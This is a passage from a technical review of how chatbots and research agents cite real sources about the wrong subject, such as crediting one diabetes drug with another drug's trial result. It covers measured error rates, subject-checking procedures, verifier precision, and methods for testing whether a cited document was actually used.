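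The researchers also traced errors in the finished reports to the agent that introduced them. In AI-Q, 84.7% came from the orchestrator, 14.8% from a researcher agent and 0.4% from a searcher agent. The orchestrator accounted for 52.6% of the errors in MS-Agent and all of them in TrajectoryKit. About 31% of AI-Q's errors were statements that the sub-agent's material didn't support, and the rest were citation problems. In TrajectoryKit, 95% were unsupported statements, often precise statistics attributed to sources that didn't contain them.

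The tracing method probably overstates the orchestrator's share. It works backward from the final report and stops at the first sub-agent it finds that made a mistake. If a researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops its link, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator. The judge's labels also matched those of human annotators on only 76% of 50 sentences.

A follow-up test on 50 tasks gives some support to the idea that merging causes the errors. Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q's orchestrator the original snippets in place of the researchers' notes. The share of claims with supporting citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, although each figure has a standard error of about 4 points. The share of appropriate citations rose from 87.6% to 94.1%.

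The method would miss a substitution that began with the search, because it compares each sub-agent's output with its input and never with the user's question.

### Real papers attached to the wrong claims

*OpenBioRQ* tested three open models that could use ten search tools for up to ten rounds per question. The judge model, GLM-5.1, rated 37.4% of their 4,649 citations as fully supporting the claim, 46.7% as partially supporting it, and 15.9% as wrong-paper citations, meaning real papers that don't support the claim. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, rated 10.6% of a slightly larger set as wrong-paper citations.

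| Model | Citations | Full support | Wrong paper, GLM judge | Wrong paper, Opus judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 41.2% | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 29.8% | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 4.1% | 56.7% | 64.9% |

GLM-5.1's rates come from only 97 citations, and the paper describes them as fragile. DeepSeek-V4 supplied 72% of the citations, so the overall rate of 15.9% mostly reflects that model. Weighting the three models equally would raise the rate to about 30%, but mainly because of GLM-5.1's 97 citations.

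The number of searches doesn't explain the differences in the models' wrong-paper rates. On the main set of questions, Qwen3.6 averaged 6.1 tool calls per question, DeepSeek-V4 averaged 8.3, and GLM-5.1 averaged 12.6. DeepSeek-V4, in the middle, had the lowest wrong-paper rate.

One case shows why this isn't a rate of substitution. A model wrote that a COVID-19 vaccine remained about 91% effective, which was roughly right, and named the correct trial. But the identifier it gave led to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine, so the answer hadn't come from that study.

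Partly supporting papers may be closer to substitution, because some of them studied the wrong population. When a judge applied a stricter standard to 25 of these papers, it reclassified 10 as not supporting the claim. At that rate, about 25% of papers would be wrong. But people without medical expertise flagged fewer citations than the judge models did, and often disagreed with them. The true rate will remain uncertain until medical experts check a sample.

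A smaller audit found citations even further off topic. In *BizSage*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 98 citations in 20 literature surveys by InternAgent-1.5, a research agent they had asked about business and economics. Five of the cited works didn't exist. About 40% of the rest came from unrelated fields, a problem the researchers call domain drift. That is fewer than 40 citations, and the researchers built a competing agent. It searches a fixed collection of papers on economics, finance, operations management and statistics, so it could hardly drift as far.

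Domain drift should be easier for a reader to spot than the wrong drug's trial, provided the reader looks at the title.

### Dead links and misleading ones

Invented links are a separate problem from retrieval substitution. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) counted a broken link as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, had no copy of the page, and as stale if it had one. The archive is incomplete, so some "invented" links may once have worked.

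Two research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for eight models with ordinary search. But the agents' average is misleading, because Gemini's agent invented 13.3% and OpenAI's invented 3.5%, which was lower than most of the ordinary models. When Rao and colleagues gave three other models a tool that tests only whether a linked page exists, dead links fell to less than 1% for each model.

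Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, studied citation errors other than broken links. They put 11,200 questions from specialist Stack Exchange forums to ten models with web search and compared the sentences in the answers with the pages cited for them. In 30.6% of the 761,495 citations whose pages they could retrieve, the sentence misrepresented the page or made a claim the page didn't contain. In 27.1%, the page was an unsuitable type of source for the subject, such as a personal blog cited in answer to a medical question.

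Models that did well on one measure often did badly on the other. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources 8.0% of the time but misrepresented its sources 42.3% of the time. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 30.1% and 12.3%. On a question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health accurately, while Google's and Perplexity's cited marketing blogs that mostly didn't support the models' claims.

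These rates don't measure substitution either. Seo and colleagues judged suitability by page type and general subject, such as medicine or law, so a government page about the wrong drug would count as suitable.

The share of citations that misrepresented the source fell from 33.7% in responses with one to five citations to 28.2% in those with more than 20, while the share of unsuitable sources rose from 22.4% to 31.7%. This bears on the overload explanation, because it suggests that more sources don't always mean less support. However, different models may have produced most of the short and long responses, and a model can search a lot without citing much.

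Claude Sonnet misrepresented its source in only 13.1% of citations, but it gave nearly 13 citations per response, and 62.9% of its responses contained at least one such error.

### What extra search corrects

More searching can fix an error if the intended source exists and the agent missed it the first time. *W&D* (2026) gives an example from an agent that can run several searches at once. The agent had to find what percentage of parliamentary seats in Northern Africa women held in 2021, according to United Nations data. When it ran one search at a time, it relied on an unofficial database and gave the wrong answer. When it ran several at once, it found the official UN report and chose that.

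Finding the right document doesn't always lead to a correct answer. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) tested whether two open models could recover from a wrong answer earlier in the conversation. Returning 20 results per search instead of 5 raised the share of relevant documents the agents found by 8.6 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points (confidence interval −5.0 to 6.0).

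One reason is that the agents often didn't open the right page, even when the researchers placed it at the top of the results. When Pagadala and colleagues put the decisive passage directly into the prompt on about 25 selected questions, accuracy was 51.0 points higher for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points higher for Nemotron than with a neutral passage. Nemotron still searched until it ran out of attempts, without answering, in 19 of 51 runs. These experiments tested wider searches and better delivery of evidence, so they don't show what a longer search would have done.

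Agents that search more tend to produce better reports overall. *LifeSearch* (2026) tested 12 systems on everyday and work-related research and found a strong correlation (0.76) between the number of steps and the score. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 86.2 steps and scored 63.4%, while GLM-5.2 averaged 11.0 steps and scored 37.1%. But GPT-5.6 Sol may simply be a better model that also searches more, and the paper doesn't treat the correlation as causal. The score also rewards coverage, so a report could gain points by including more correct facts even if a larger share of its claims were badly sourced.

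*HiEviDR-Bench* (2026) suggests that the benefit may come more from rejecting irrelevant documents than from finding relevant ones. Research agents didn't consistently find more of the relevant evidence than basic RAG systems using the same models. They did better mainly at leaving out irrelevant evidence and keeping the report connected to its sources.

If the intended source isn't in the index, further searches can only return more adjacent documents. A longer search then helps only if the agent concludes that the source is missing and tells the user.

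The depth test used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and most of the other results come from models of that generation or from smaller open ones. Zyskind's study of overstated sources included GPT-6 and Claude Fable models, but it didn't vary the amount of searching. The newest agents may be better at rejecting adjacent documents, or they may make the same errors in longer reports. To find out, researchers could give one agent the same questions with different search limits, include some questions whose intended source is missing, and count the answers that come from an adjacent document.

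## Which checks catch a real source used for the wrong subject?

A check can reliably catch retrieval substitution only if it compares the user's question with the cited source. Most automatic checks compare other things, so an answer that credits ertugliflozin with empagliflozin's result can pass them. Caruzzo and colleagues point out that this kind of answer can be free of hallucinations, score almost perfectly on faithfulness and cite only real sources.

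### The usual checks

Suppose the chatbot answers the ertugliflozin question with "Yes, the drug reduced cardiovascular deaths by 38%", quotes "38% relative risk reduction", and links to the empagliflozin trial report. The table shows how this answer does on five checks, and how it would do if it said "ertugliflozin" instead of "the drug".

| Check | What it compares | Answer says "the drug" | Answer says "ertugliflozin" |
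|---|---|---|---|
| Link works | Link and web page | Pass | Pass |
| Quotation exists | Quoted words and cited page | Pass | Pass |
| Answer is on topic | Answer and question | Pass | Pass |
| Passage implies the claim | Claim and cited passage | Pass | Should fail |
| Subject check | Question and cited source | Fail | Fail |

Both versions pass the first three checks because the link opens, the quoted words are in the report, and the answer is about cardiovascular deaths.

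Some evaluations also score how relevant the passage is to the question. This is the right comparison, but relevance is a matter of degree, and the empagliflozin report would probably score well on this check too.

The entailment check has the best chance of catching the error. It estimates the probability that a passage supports a claim, and accepts the claim if that probability reaches a threshold such as 0.5. But the check doesn't take the question as an input, so "the drug reduced cardiovascular deaths by 38%" gets the same score whether the user asked about ertugliflozin, empagliflozin or aspirin.

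*SEVA* (Yuan, Nian and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to check claims against sources and explain its verdicts. The model's prompt contains the claim and the source but not the question. In one example, the claim is "The drug reduced mortality by 30%", and the source says "the treatment" lowered death rates by about a third. The model accepts the claim with a confidence of 0.92, which is reasonable if both texts are about the same drug. But neither text names the drug, so the model would give the same verdict if they were about different drugs.

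Even a claim that names ertugliflozin may pass a check against a fragment that mentions only "the treatment group", because the checker has to infer which treatment that was.

Scores built from these checks have the same weakness. To offset it, Chaganti multiplied the share of supported claims by the share of the experts' papers that the system cited. A system that supports 90% of its claims but cites 40% of those papers would score 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. This works in a benchmark, but a chatbot answering a new question has no list of the right papers.

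A single score also doesn't show what kind of error occurred. *CHI* (2026) points out that a summary with three wrong names can get the same score as one with three wrong numbers. More detailed labels help a little. *NLPCC 2026 Task 10* (2026) describes an entry in a competition that sorted citations into supported, overstated, topical match and irrelevant. A topical match is a paper on the right topic that lacks the claimed evidence, and 376 of the 2,162 labelled examples had this label. It would apply to both the empagliflozin report and a paper about ertugliflozin that doesn't report deaths.

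Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, examined the evidence that automatic fact-checkers gave for accepting a claim. They call it an "identity" error when the evidence is about the wrong person, organization, object or event, and a "predicate" error when the entity is right but the property, quantity or time is wrong. Evidence about the wrong drug would be an identity error, but evidence about the wrong year's minimum wage would be a predicate error, so counting only identity errors would miss some substitutions.

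### A subject check, step by step

A subject check can use the same language models as the other checks, but it gives them the question as well. It has five steps:

1. Split the answer into claims that make sense on their own.
2. Record what the question is about, including the entity, date, version, place and population.
3. Record the same details for the finding in the cited document, using its title as well as the passage.
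4. Compare the two records and label each detail a match, a mismatch or unclear.
5. If something doesn't match, check whether the answer tells the user.

The last step keeps the check from rejecting an honest answer that says the search found only an empagliflozin trial. The table shows the comparison for the ertugliflozin question. It includes the outcome because that also changes the answer.

| Detail | Question | Cited finding | Label |
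|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | Ertugliflozin | Empagliflozin | Mismatch |
| Outcome | Cardiovascular death | Cardiovascular death | Match |
| Population | Type 2 diabetes | Type 2 diabetes with cardiovascular disease | Unclear |
| Date | Not specified | Published in 2015 | Nothing to compare |

We can't tell whether the user matches the trial's population because the user didn't mention whether they have cardiovascular disease. Even if the drug had matched, a careful answer would have included who took part in the trial.

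Splitting the answer can remove a detail needed to check it. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about Albert Einstein's theory of relativity and his Nobel Prize. Splitting it produces "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921", which nobody can check without knowing who "he" is. The system flags the missing name and puts it back.

A subject check must take a missing name from the answer or the question. If a program took it from the cited document, it would turn "the drug reduced deaths" into "empagliflozin reduced deaths", and the claim would pass even if the answer was about another drug. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) avoids this problem by reviewing split claims with a prompt that includes the user's question and the surrounding text and forbids outside knowledge. Its splitting step can also return "Cannot be decontextualized"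 when a sentence is too ambiguous to stand alone.

Medical answers may be harder to split than the texts researchers usually test these methods on. Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) argue in *MedScore* that existing systems are poorly suited to free-form medical answers because most evaluations use objective, formulaic texts about particular entities. Splitting advice such as "this may help if your kidneys are healthy" could easily drop the condition about kidneys.

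The model should record what the document is about before it sees what the user wanted, because otherwise it may copy the expected drug into the record. *EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar safeguard in a system that fills in tables from reports of prostate cancer trials. Each of the 133 columns has a definition that specifies the statistic, population, treatment group, timepoint and unit. A verifier reads the cited page and works out its own answer for the column before comparing it with the proposed value. Without this step, the verifier might approve a number because it appears on the page, even if it is the answer to a different question.

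The verifier also needs to see enough of the document. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* that checking only the beginning of each cited passage makes the rate of unsupported citations look several times higher than it is. The title matters for a subject check because it may be the only place near the result that names the drug.

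### Comparing the details

Zyskind's study of overstated sources suggests that current models can usually make this comparison when told to, but may still not report a mismatch in the final answer, so it makes sense to have ordinary code apply the rules.

*PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) tested an agent that reviewed public records, such as security reports and clinical trial registrations, against a list of requirements. Across 480 tasks, the agent 26.7% of the time reported conclusions that its own checks didn't justify, although it could see the requirements. Adding a separate program that recorded each check and blocked any conclusion without the required results eliminated these errors. However, such a program can't verify that a recorded result is correct. If the model wrongly records the trial's drug as ertugliflozin, the program will report a match.

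Missing details need their own label because a document that doesn't mention a date isn't evidence of the right date. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, apply this principle to the related problem of answers that don't disclose a source's interest in the subject, such as a review by a paid affiliate. Their audit requires four yes-or-no judgments based on the question, source and answer together, and a case stays unresolved if any judgment is missing. This leaves 65 of the 81 possible combinations of yes, no and missing unresolved, compared with 15 if one clear "no" were enough to settle a case.

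A subject check could fail a source on a single mismatch but pass it only if it matches every condition in the question. For example, the wrong drug is enough to fail a source, even if the date is unknown. If no mismatch is found but a condition is unclear, the model should look at the document again or add a caveat to the answer.

Checking details separately can also lose the meaning of the whole claim. Dey and Collomosse had small models split claims into who, what, when, where, why and how, and look for evidence on each part. With this method, one model's accuracy on a set of claims fell from 88.7% to 61.1%, then rose to 78.7% when it rechecked the evidence against the full claim. A subject check works best alongside an entailment check of the full claim, because a source can match the question on every detail and still report a different result.

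### Aliases, combination products and several drugs in one document

Checking names can reject a right source or accept a wrong one. A program that compares spellings would treat ertugliflozin and its brand name, Steglatro, as different drugs. Allowing for small spelling differences would be dangerous, because "ertugliflozin" and "empagliflozin" differ in only three of their 13 letters. A list of each drug's generic, brand and development names is safer. Telling apart people who share a name requires other details, such as an occupation or date of birth.

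Combination products are harder to check. Steglujan contains ertugliflozin and another diabetes drug, sitagliptin. A trial comparing Steglujan with a placebo wouldn't show what ertugliflozin does alone, although a search for "ertugliflozin" would find a match. If both groups took sitagliptin and only one also took ertugliflozin, the difference in the groups' results would be evidence about ertugliflozin. The check therefore has to record what each group took.

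Checking a document's title may not be enough when the document covers several drugs. The introduction to an ertugliflozin trial report might mention that empagliflozin lowered cardiovascular deaths by 38%. A chatbot asked about ertugliflozin could copy this figure and cite a report with the right drug in its title. To catch this error, the check has to identify which drug the finding is about, as well as which drug the document is about.

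*EVis+* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in a tool that helps geoscientists compare their data with published research. The tool is designed to extract each paper's own findings and leave out results the paper only cites. When an early prototype didn't separate the two, a geoscientist working on the project quickly lost trust in its output. The distinction would have helped with the legal answer that relied on a passage in *Reynolds* describing the overruled *Casey* decision.

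### What exact quotations add

Each recorded detail is easier to check if the system stores an exact quotation for it. For the drug, the system could store the title of the trial report, "Empagliflozin, Cardiovascular Outcomes, and Mortality in Type 2 Diabetes". A simple text search can confirm that the title is in the document, and a reader can immediately see that it names the wrong drug. The quotation "38% relative risk reduction" is also in the document but doesn't identify the drug, so the system needs a quotation for the subject as well as the result.

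A quotation doesn't guarantee that a value is right. In Ahuja and colleagues' system, every value had a page and a quotation, and the verifier reproduced 98.9% of the values in its own reading. But the table's overall accuracy was 91.7%, and some of the shortfall came from blank or incomplete cells.

Requiring a quotation for every number would also reject some correct values. About 18% of the system's numeric values weren't printed on the cited page, for instance because the system had calculated them or read them from a figure. A better rule for calculated values would be to quote the numbers used in the calculation.

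### The entity-attribution verifier

Caruzzo and colleagues tested an entity-attribution verifier, which checks whether the cited evidence applies to the drug in the question. They compared its verdicts with human labels, weighted to correct for how they had chosen the sample. Of the answers it flagged, 97.0% did use evidence for the wrong drug (precision), and it flagged 98.7% of the answers with this error (recall).

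They write that no existing evaluation framework includes such a check. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* also uses retrieved evidence to find entity errors, but it is designed to detect hallucinations, not real evidence about the wrong drug.

The verifier's results are much better than those of general citation checkers, perhaps because its task is narrower. But it checks only the entity, so it wouldn't catch a trial of the right drug in the wrong population. It also can't supply the missing evidence. Dey and Collomosse point out that in fact-checking, too, a later verifier can reject evidence about the wrong entity but can't restore a passage that the system never selected.

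### When the error is rare

The deployed system that Caruzzo and colleagues studied made this error in 7.8% of drug-disease pairs. If we apply that rate to 1,000 answers, the verifier's results work out as follows:

- 78 answers use the wrong drug's evidence, and 922 don't.
- The verifier catches 98.7% of the 78, which is 77, and misses one.
- The 77 make up 97.0% of all flagged answers, so it flags about 79 in total, including about 2 false alarms.

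The false-alarm rate is therefore about 2.4 in 922, or 0.26%. For an error rate π, a recall r and a false-alarm rate f, the precision is

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

If errors become rarer while r and f stay the same, the verifier catches fewer errors but raises about as many false alarms. The table shows the effect per 1,000 answers. The highest rate, 13.6%, is for recently approved drugs.

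| Error rate | Errors | Errors caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 136 | 134 | 2.2 | 98% |
| 7.8% | 78 | 77 | 2.4 | 97% |
| 1% | 10 | 9.9 | 2.6 | 79% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 28% |

If 1% of answers contain this error, about one flag in five is false. A rate that low is plausible outside medicine. In the February 2026 news test by Suzgun and colleagues, 0.5% of answers attached a fact to the wrong entity.

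The calculation assumes that the 97.0% precision applies at an error rate of 7.8%. This is plausible because the human labels were weighted, which is usually done to make a sample represent the population it came from. But if the precision came from a set in which half the answers were wrong, the false-alarm rate would be about 3.1%. Precision would then be 73% at an error rate of 7.8% and 25% at an error rate of 1%.

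The false-alarm rate may also be imprecise. If it came from the 740 pairs in the deployed system, it would mean about two false alarms among the 682 correct answers. Five false alarms would lower the precision at a 1% error rate to about 58%.

The check can still be useful despite its low precision. At a 1% error rate, it would reduce the number of undetected errors in 1,000 answers from 10 to about 0.1. Three false alarms do little harm if a flag only triggers another search, but if a flag deletes the answer, three users lose a correct one.

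### How often other verifiers are wrong

General citation checkers make many more mistakes. Goo and colleagues tested five of them on 208 scientific claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a passage. The last column of the table applies the calculation above, with 7.8% of the citations unsupported.

| Verifier | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected | Precision of its flags at a 7.8% error rate |
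|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% | 31% |
| OpenScholar's judge | 50% | 92% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% | 13% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% | 10% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% | 10% |

Even the best of these verifiers would raise about two false alarms for every error it caught. Their results differ largely because some are stricter than others. The three that give a continuous score separated supported from unsupported claims about equally well, so changing their thresholds would make their results more similar. These verifiers are older or smaller models, and a leading model of late 2026 would probably do better.

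Published error rates depend heavily on how strict the verifier is. On identical answers from research systems, different verifiers called anywhere from about 3% to about 18% of citations unsupported. Goo and colleagues attribute much of this gap to strict verifiers rejecting good citations. The verifiers also disagreed about which citations were bad. In a sample of 300, one verifier accepted between 60% and 80% of the citations that another flagged.

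Goo and colleagues propose choosing the threshold from human labels. Take n citations that people have judged unsupported and sort their scores from lowest to highest. To catch a share 1 − α of such citations, use the score at position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

as the threshold, and flag every new citation that scores no higher. With 99 labelled citations and a target of 90%, k is 90, so the 90th-lowest score becomes the threshold. This guarantees an average catch rate of at least 90%, provided that new unsupported citations are similar to the labelled ones.

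Goo and colleagues set a score threshold using irrelevant passages from the same paper, which averaged 0.20. The threshold caught 90% of these cases, but only 37% of the claims that people had labelled as unsupported by passages on the same topic, which averaged 0.50. A citation to the wrong drug's trial is on topic, so it is likely to be one of the harder cases. Developers who test a verifier on random mismatches may therefore greatly overestimate how many substitutions it will catch.

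SEVA was also weak on entity substitutions. Yuan and colleagues report 42% accuracy on these, compared with 78% on fabricated information. On a separate set of 1,590 claims, the three-billion-parameter version rejected 35.9% of the supported claims and accepted 25.4% of the unsupported ones.

The model did catch a claim that Marie Curie discovered penicillin, when the source credited Alexander Fleming. Yuan and colleagues say it missed a subtler error, a claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize for the photoelectric effect, when the source gave the photoelectric law as the reason. This is a poor example of an entity error, because the prize was for his discovery of that law, so accepting the claim seems right. The 42% is better evidence of the weakness.

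Yuan and colleagues trained a larger version of the model on altered claims, with more examples of the error types it handled worst. Its score rose by 14.9 points on one benchmark but fell by 12.4 on another. After one round of this training, the model accepted a claim it had previously rejected, that carrots significantly improve night vision in healthy adults. The source said that extra vitamin A doesn't measurably help adults who already get enough. Yuan and colleagues think the model had learned to focus on names and numbers and become more lenient about qualifiers. A subject check has to cover qualifiers too, because a result for people with a deficiency may not apply to healthy adults.

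### When a rejection is wrong

Ahuja and colleagues tested a policy of automatically dropping any value the verifier doesn't confirm. The system dropped values in 2.1% of the table's cells, and 53% of those values were correct. Under a second policy, another agent took the verifier's negative readings into account but could overrule them. The system then dropped values in 1.1% of cells, and half of those values were correct.

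The verifier often missed values that were there, and it couldn't distinguish these misses from real absences. For the same reason, a subject check should label a missing detail unclear and report a mismatch only when it finds a conflicting detail. Ahuja and colleagues' final design keeps an unconfirmed value, marks it and sends it to a person for review.

Strict rules can also override good judgments. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested a fact-checking system built on a nine-billion-parameter model. After the model reached a verdict, a program checked it against several rules, such as that at least one passage must support the verdict, and changed any verdict that broke a rule to "not enough information".

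In the main test, the system gave this verdict for 34 claims that the evidence should have settled. The model had all the necessary evidence for 33 of them. It declined to decide on 15 of those, and the rules overturned its verdict on the other 18. On a set of real-world claims, the rules lowered accuracy by six points, to 65.0%.

One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country. The model found the right passage and correctly reasoned that it refuted the claim, but entered the verdict "supported". The program detected that no passage supported the claim and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

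## How can one test whether the cited source was used?

A subject check can show that a cited trial is about the wrong drug, but not where the chatbot got its figure. If a chatbot credits ertugliflozin with 38% fewer cardiovascular deaths, it may have copied the number from the empagliflozin report or learned it in training. An auditor needs to know which, because a better search could fix the first error but might not fix the second. The three main ways to find out are to remove or change the document, look at the model's internal signals, or ask the model.

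Checking that a cited passage supports a claim doesn't show that the model used the passage, because the passage and the model's memory may agree, as Yu, Xing and colleagues point out in *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026). Abbas and colleagues tested whether an entailment check could still tell remembered claims from claims based on the passages. On average across six models, the check gave the remembered claim the lower score about 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

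They attribute this to the structure of the problem, because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That explanation fits ordinary searches better than their experiment. They had edited the true value out of every passage. As a result, for the model they examined most closely, none of the 35 remembered claims cited a passage containing the claimed value, so a good checker should have rejected them all.

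### Removing a document

*The Deterministic Horizon*, a work on trustworthy AI systems, gives a simple formula for a document's influence. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) defines the counterfactual attribution score of document d for claim c as

CAS(d, c) = Pr(c | d present) − Pr(c | d removed).

Suppose a search returned the empagliflozin trial report, which the chatbot cited, and a news article, which it didn't. An auditor calculates how likely the model is to write "38%" at that point in its answer, first with both documents present, then with one or both removed. The table gives made-up probabilities for three situations.

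| Where the model can get the figure | Both documents | Without the cited report | Without the uncited article | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the report | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.04 |
| The report or the article | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| The report or its own memory | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In the first row, the report scores 0.85 and the article 0.01, so the figure came from the report. In the other two rows, the report scores 0.02. An auditor who removed only the report would conclude that the model had answered from memory in both, which is wrong for the second row. Removing both documents distinguishes the two cases. Even in the third row, the model may have read the figure in the report, because the low score shows only that it didn't need the report to answer.

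A model may also need two documents together to produce its answer. One might contain the 38% figure for empagliflozin, and the other the claim that ertugliflozin works the same way. Removing either might then lower the answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.10, so each document would score 0.80. The two scores would add up to 1.60, although the probability can't fall by more than 0.90.

### How ContextCite estimates influence

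Ten documents can be kept or removed in 1,024 combinations, so testing them all is rarely practical. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced a method that tests a random sample:

1. Split the documents into sentences.
2. Make 32 versions of the input, keeping each sentence with a 50% chance.
3. For each version, calculate how likely the model is to write its original statement.
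4. Fit a formula that predicts this likelihood by adding up a weight for each sentence present.

The formula is a surrogate model, a simple stand-in for the language model, and its weights are the influence scores. The fitting procedure sets most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 versions were enough for an input of 98 sentences.

The method takes about 32 times as much computation as writing the answer, although the runs can happen in parallel and one batch covers every statement in the answer. It also needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. On two small models, it did at least as well as removing sentences one at a time.

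A formula that adds up a weight for each document works badly when documents repeat each other. Fitting one to the first row of the table, using log-odds as ContextCite does, gives the report a weight of about 5.2 and the article about 0.2. In the second row, the report gets about 2.5 and the article about 2.6, as though each supplied half the evidence, even though either one alone is enough.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also note that a sentence can depend on an earlier part of the model's answer. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", removing the source may seem to have no effect on the second sentence because it follows from the first. The same false result could occur if a chatbot repeats its 38% in a closing sentence.

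### Copies of the same fact

In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how often copies of a fact make removal tests misleading in long documents with charts and tables. In one document, the share of voters who saw "more mudslinging than in past elections" appears in a chart and a sentence on page 7, and again in a chart and a sentence on page 34. Hiding the first chart leaves the answer in three other places.

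The researchers tested four models on questions like this. Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of correct answers stayed correct when the researchers hid the location marked as evidence, but not when they hid every copy of the fact. Hiding only the marked location would have missed that these answers depended on the document. These percentages come from only 25 to 32 questions per model, all chosen because the fact appeared more than once. In a broader sample, 19.5% of questions had a copy outside the marked evidence.

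As expected, ContextCite gave the marked passage a lower score when the fact had copies, about a third of the score for a fact stated only once. Yuan and colleagues also built a tool that finds copies and hides them together, which closed 78% of the gap between hiding one copy and hiding them all. Hiding copies together shows whether an answer depends on the fact, but not which copy the model read.

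### Changing the evidence

Abbas and colleagues also tested the removal methods on their edited passages, which show whether a claim came from memory. Removing passages one at a time ranked a remembered claim as less dependent on the passages 54% to 67% of the time, depending on the model. ContextCite did so 51% of the time on the only model they tested it with.

Their best method compared the model's predictions at the disputed number with and without the documents, and averaged 79%. But it mostly detected whether the model could produce the original value without the documents. Qwen2.5-7B could do so for 220 of the claims, yet it followed the edited passage in 191 of them. At best, 45% of the method's flags were right, so acting on them would have meant questioning more sound citations than bad ones.

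ContextCite did much better in the study by Yu and colleagues, where the task was to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B would follow its memory or a passage that contradicted it. On 112 questions, ContextCite ranked the two kinds of choice correctly 87% of the time. Comparing the model's scores for the two candidate answers was right 99% of the time, but someone auditing an ordinary answer may not know both candidates.

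The Hallucination Dependence Index measures how much a model relies on evidence across many cases. Gonehal, Wen and Novey, in *The Hallucination Dependence Index*, gave four models identical prompts about 119 lung cancer cases and swapped only the bundle of evidence. If h₀ is the model's hallucination rate without the proper evidence and h₁ is the rate with it, the index amounts to

HDI = (h₀ − h₁) / h₀.

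A model whose rate falls from 50% to 10% would score 0.8. The four models' scores ranged from 0.336 to 0.984, although the share of their claims supported by the evidence varied much less, from 81.9% to 93.2%.

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest share of supported claims and a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest. The index reversed their order. Without the evidence, Gemini 3 made unsupported claims in 91.5% of cases and Gemini 2.5 in 64.8%, so the evidence reduced unsupported claims more in Gemini 3. Gonehal and colleagues treat this as a reversal in safety, but that seems too strong, because a doctor who supplies the evidence would still get more unsupported claims from Gemini 3.

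A low index is also ambiguous. GPT-5.4 mini scored low because it tended to decline to answer without evidence, so there was little invention for the evidence to prevent. A model that repeats what it memorized regardless of the evidence would also score low. To distinguish the two cases, the researchers measured how much the content of a model's answers with and without evidence overlapped. For GPT-5.4 mini, the overlap was only 3.2%. The index can't show where any single claim came from.

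### Reading attention

Attention weights determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it writes the next one. *From Attribution to Abstention* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses them in a system called ClinTrace to audit clinical summaries. For each word of a summary, ClinTrace averages the weights across the whole model and finds the source sentence that receives the most attention. It cites the source sentences that receive the most attention from enough of the words. If attention is spread thinly, it treats the summary sentence as poorly grounded.

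The evaluation used 1,662 doctor-patient conversations and 1,603 radiology reports. The first four rows of the table show how well the citations matched a reference set, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last row shows how often a supported sentence got a higher grounding score than an unsupported one, where guessing would give 50%.

| Measure | Qwen3-8B (general) | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B (medical) |
|---|---|---|
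| Attention, radiology | 92 | 97 |
| Attention, conversations | 88 | 94 |
| Model's own citations, radiology | 29 | 33 |
| Model's own citations, conversations | 34 | 42 |
| Ranking supported sentences higher | 59% | 77% |

Withholding the 20% of the medical model's output with the lowest grounding scores raised the share of supported text from 61.7% to 72.6%. The gain for the general model was small and inconsistent.

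The high citation scores show that attention usually falls on supporting text, not that the model used that text. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, made the reference set by picking the sentences that supported each part of the summary. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method is correlational, not causal. A model could settle on an answer first, then attend to a passage to find a citation for it. Attention also seems to work better for some models than others. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests, it performed nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini.

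Reading attention takes almost no extra computation, but it requires access to the model's internals. With the same access, researchers can use activation patching, as van Dort and Heuss did. Patching gives causal evidence but takes many more runs.

### Asking the model to name its source

The easiest test is to have the model name its source before it answers. *Traceable Scholarship* (2026) recommends this for research in the humanities, so that the evidence constrains the explanation. *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) describes a system that selects passages before writing from them and that cut the time people spent checking facts by almost 50%. But a model can still select a passage and then write from memory, so an auditor would have to edit the selected passage to find out whether the model used it.

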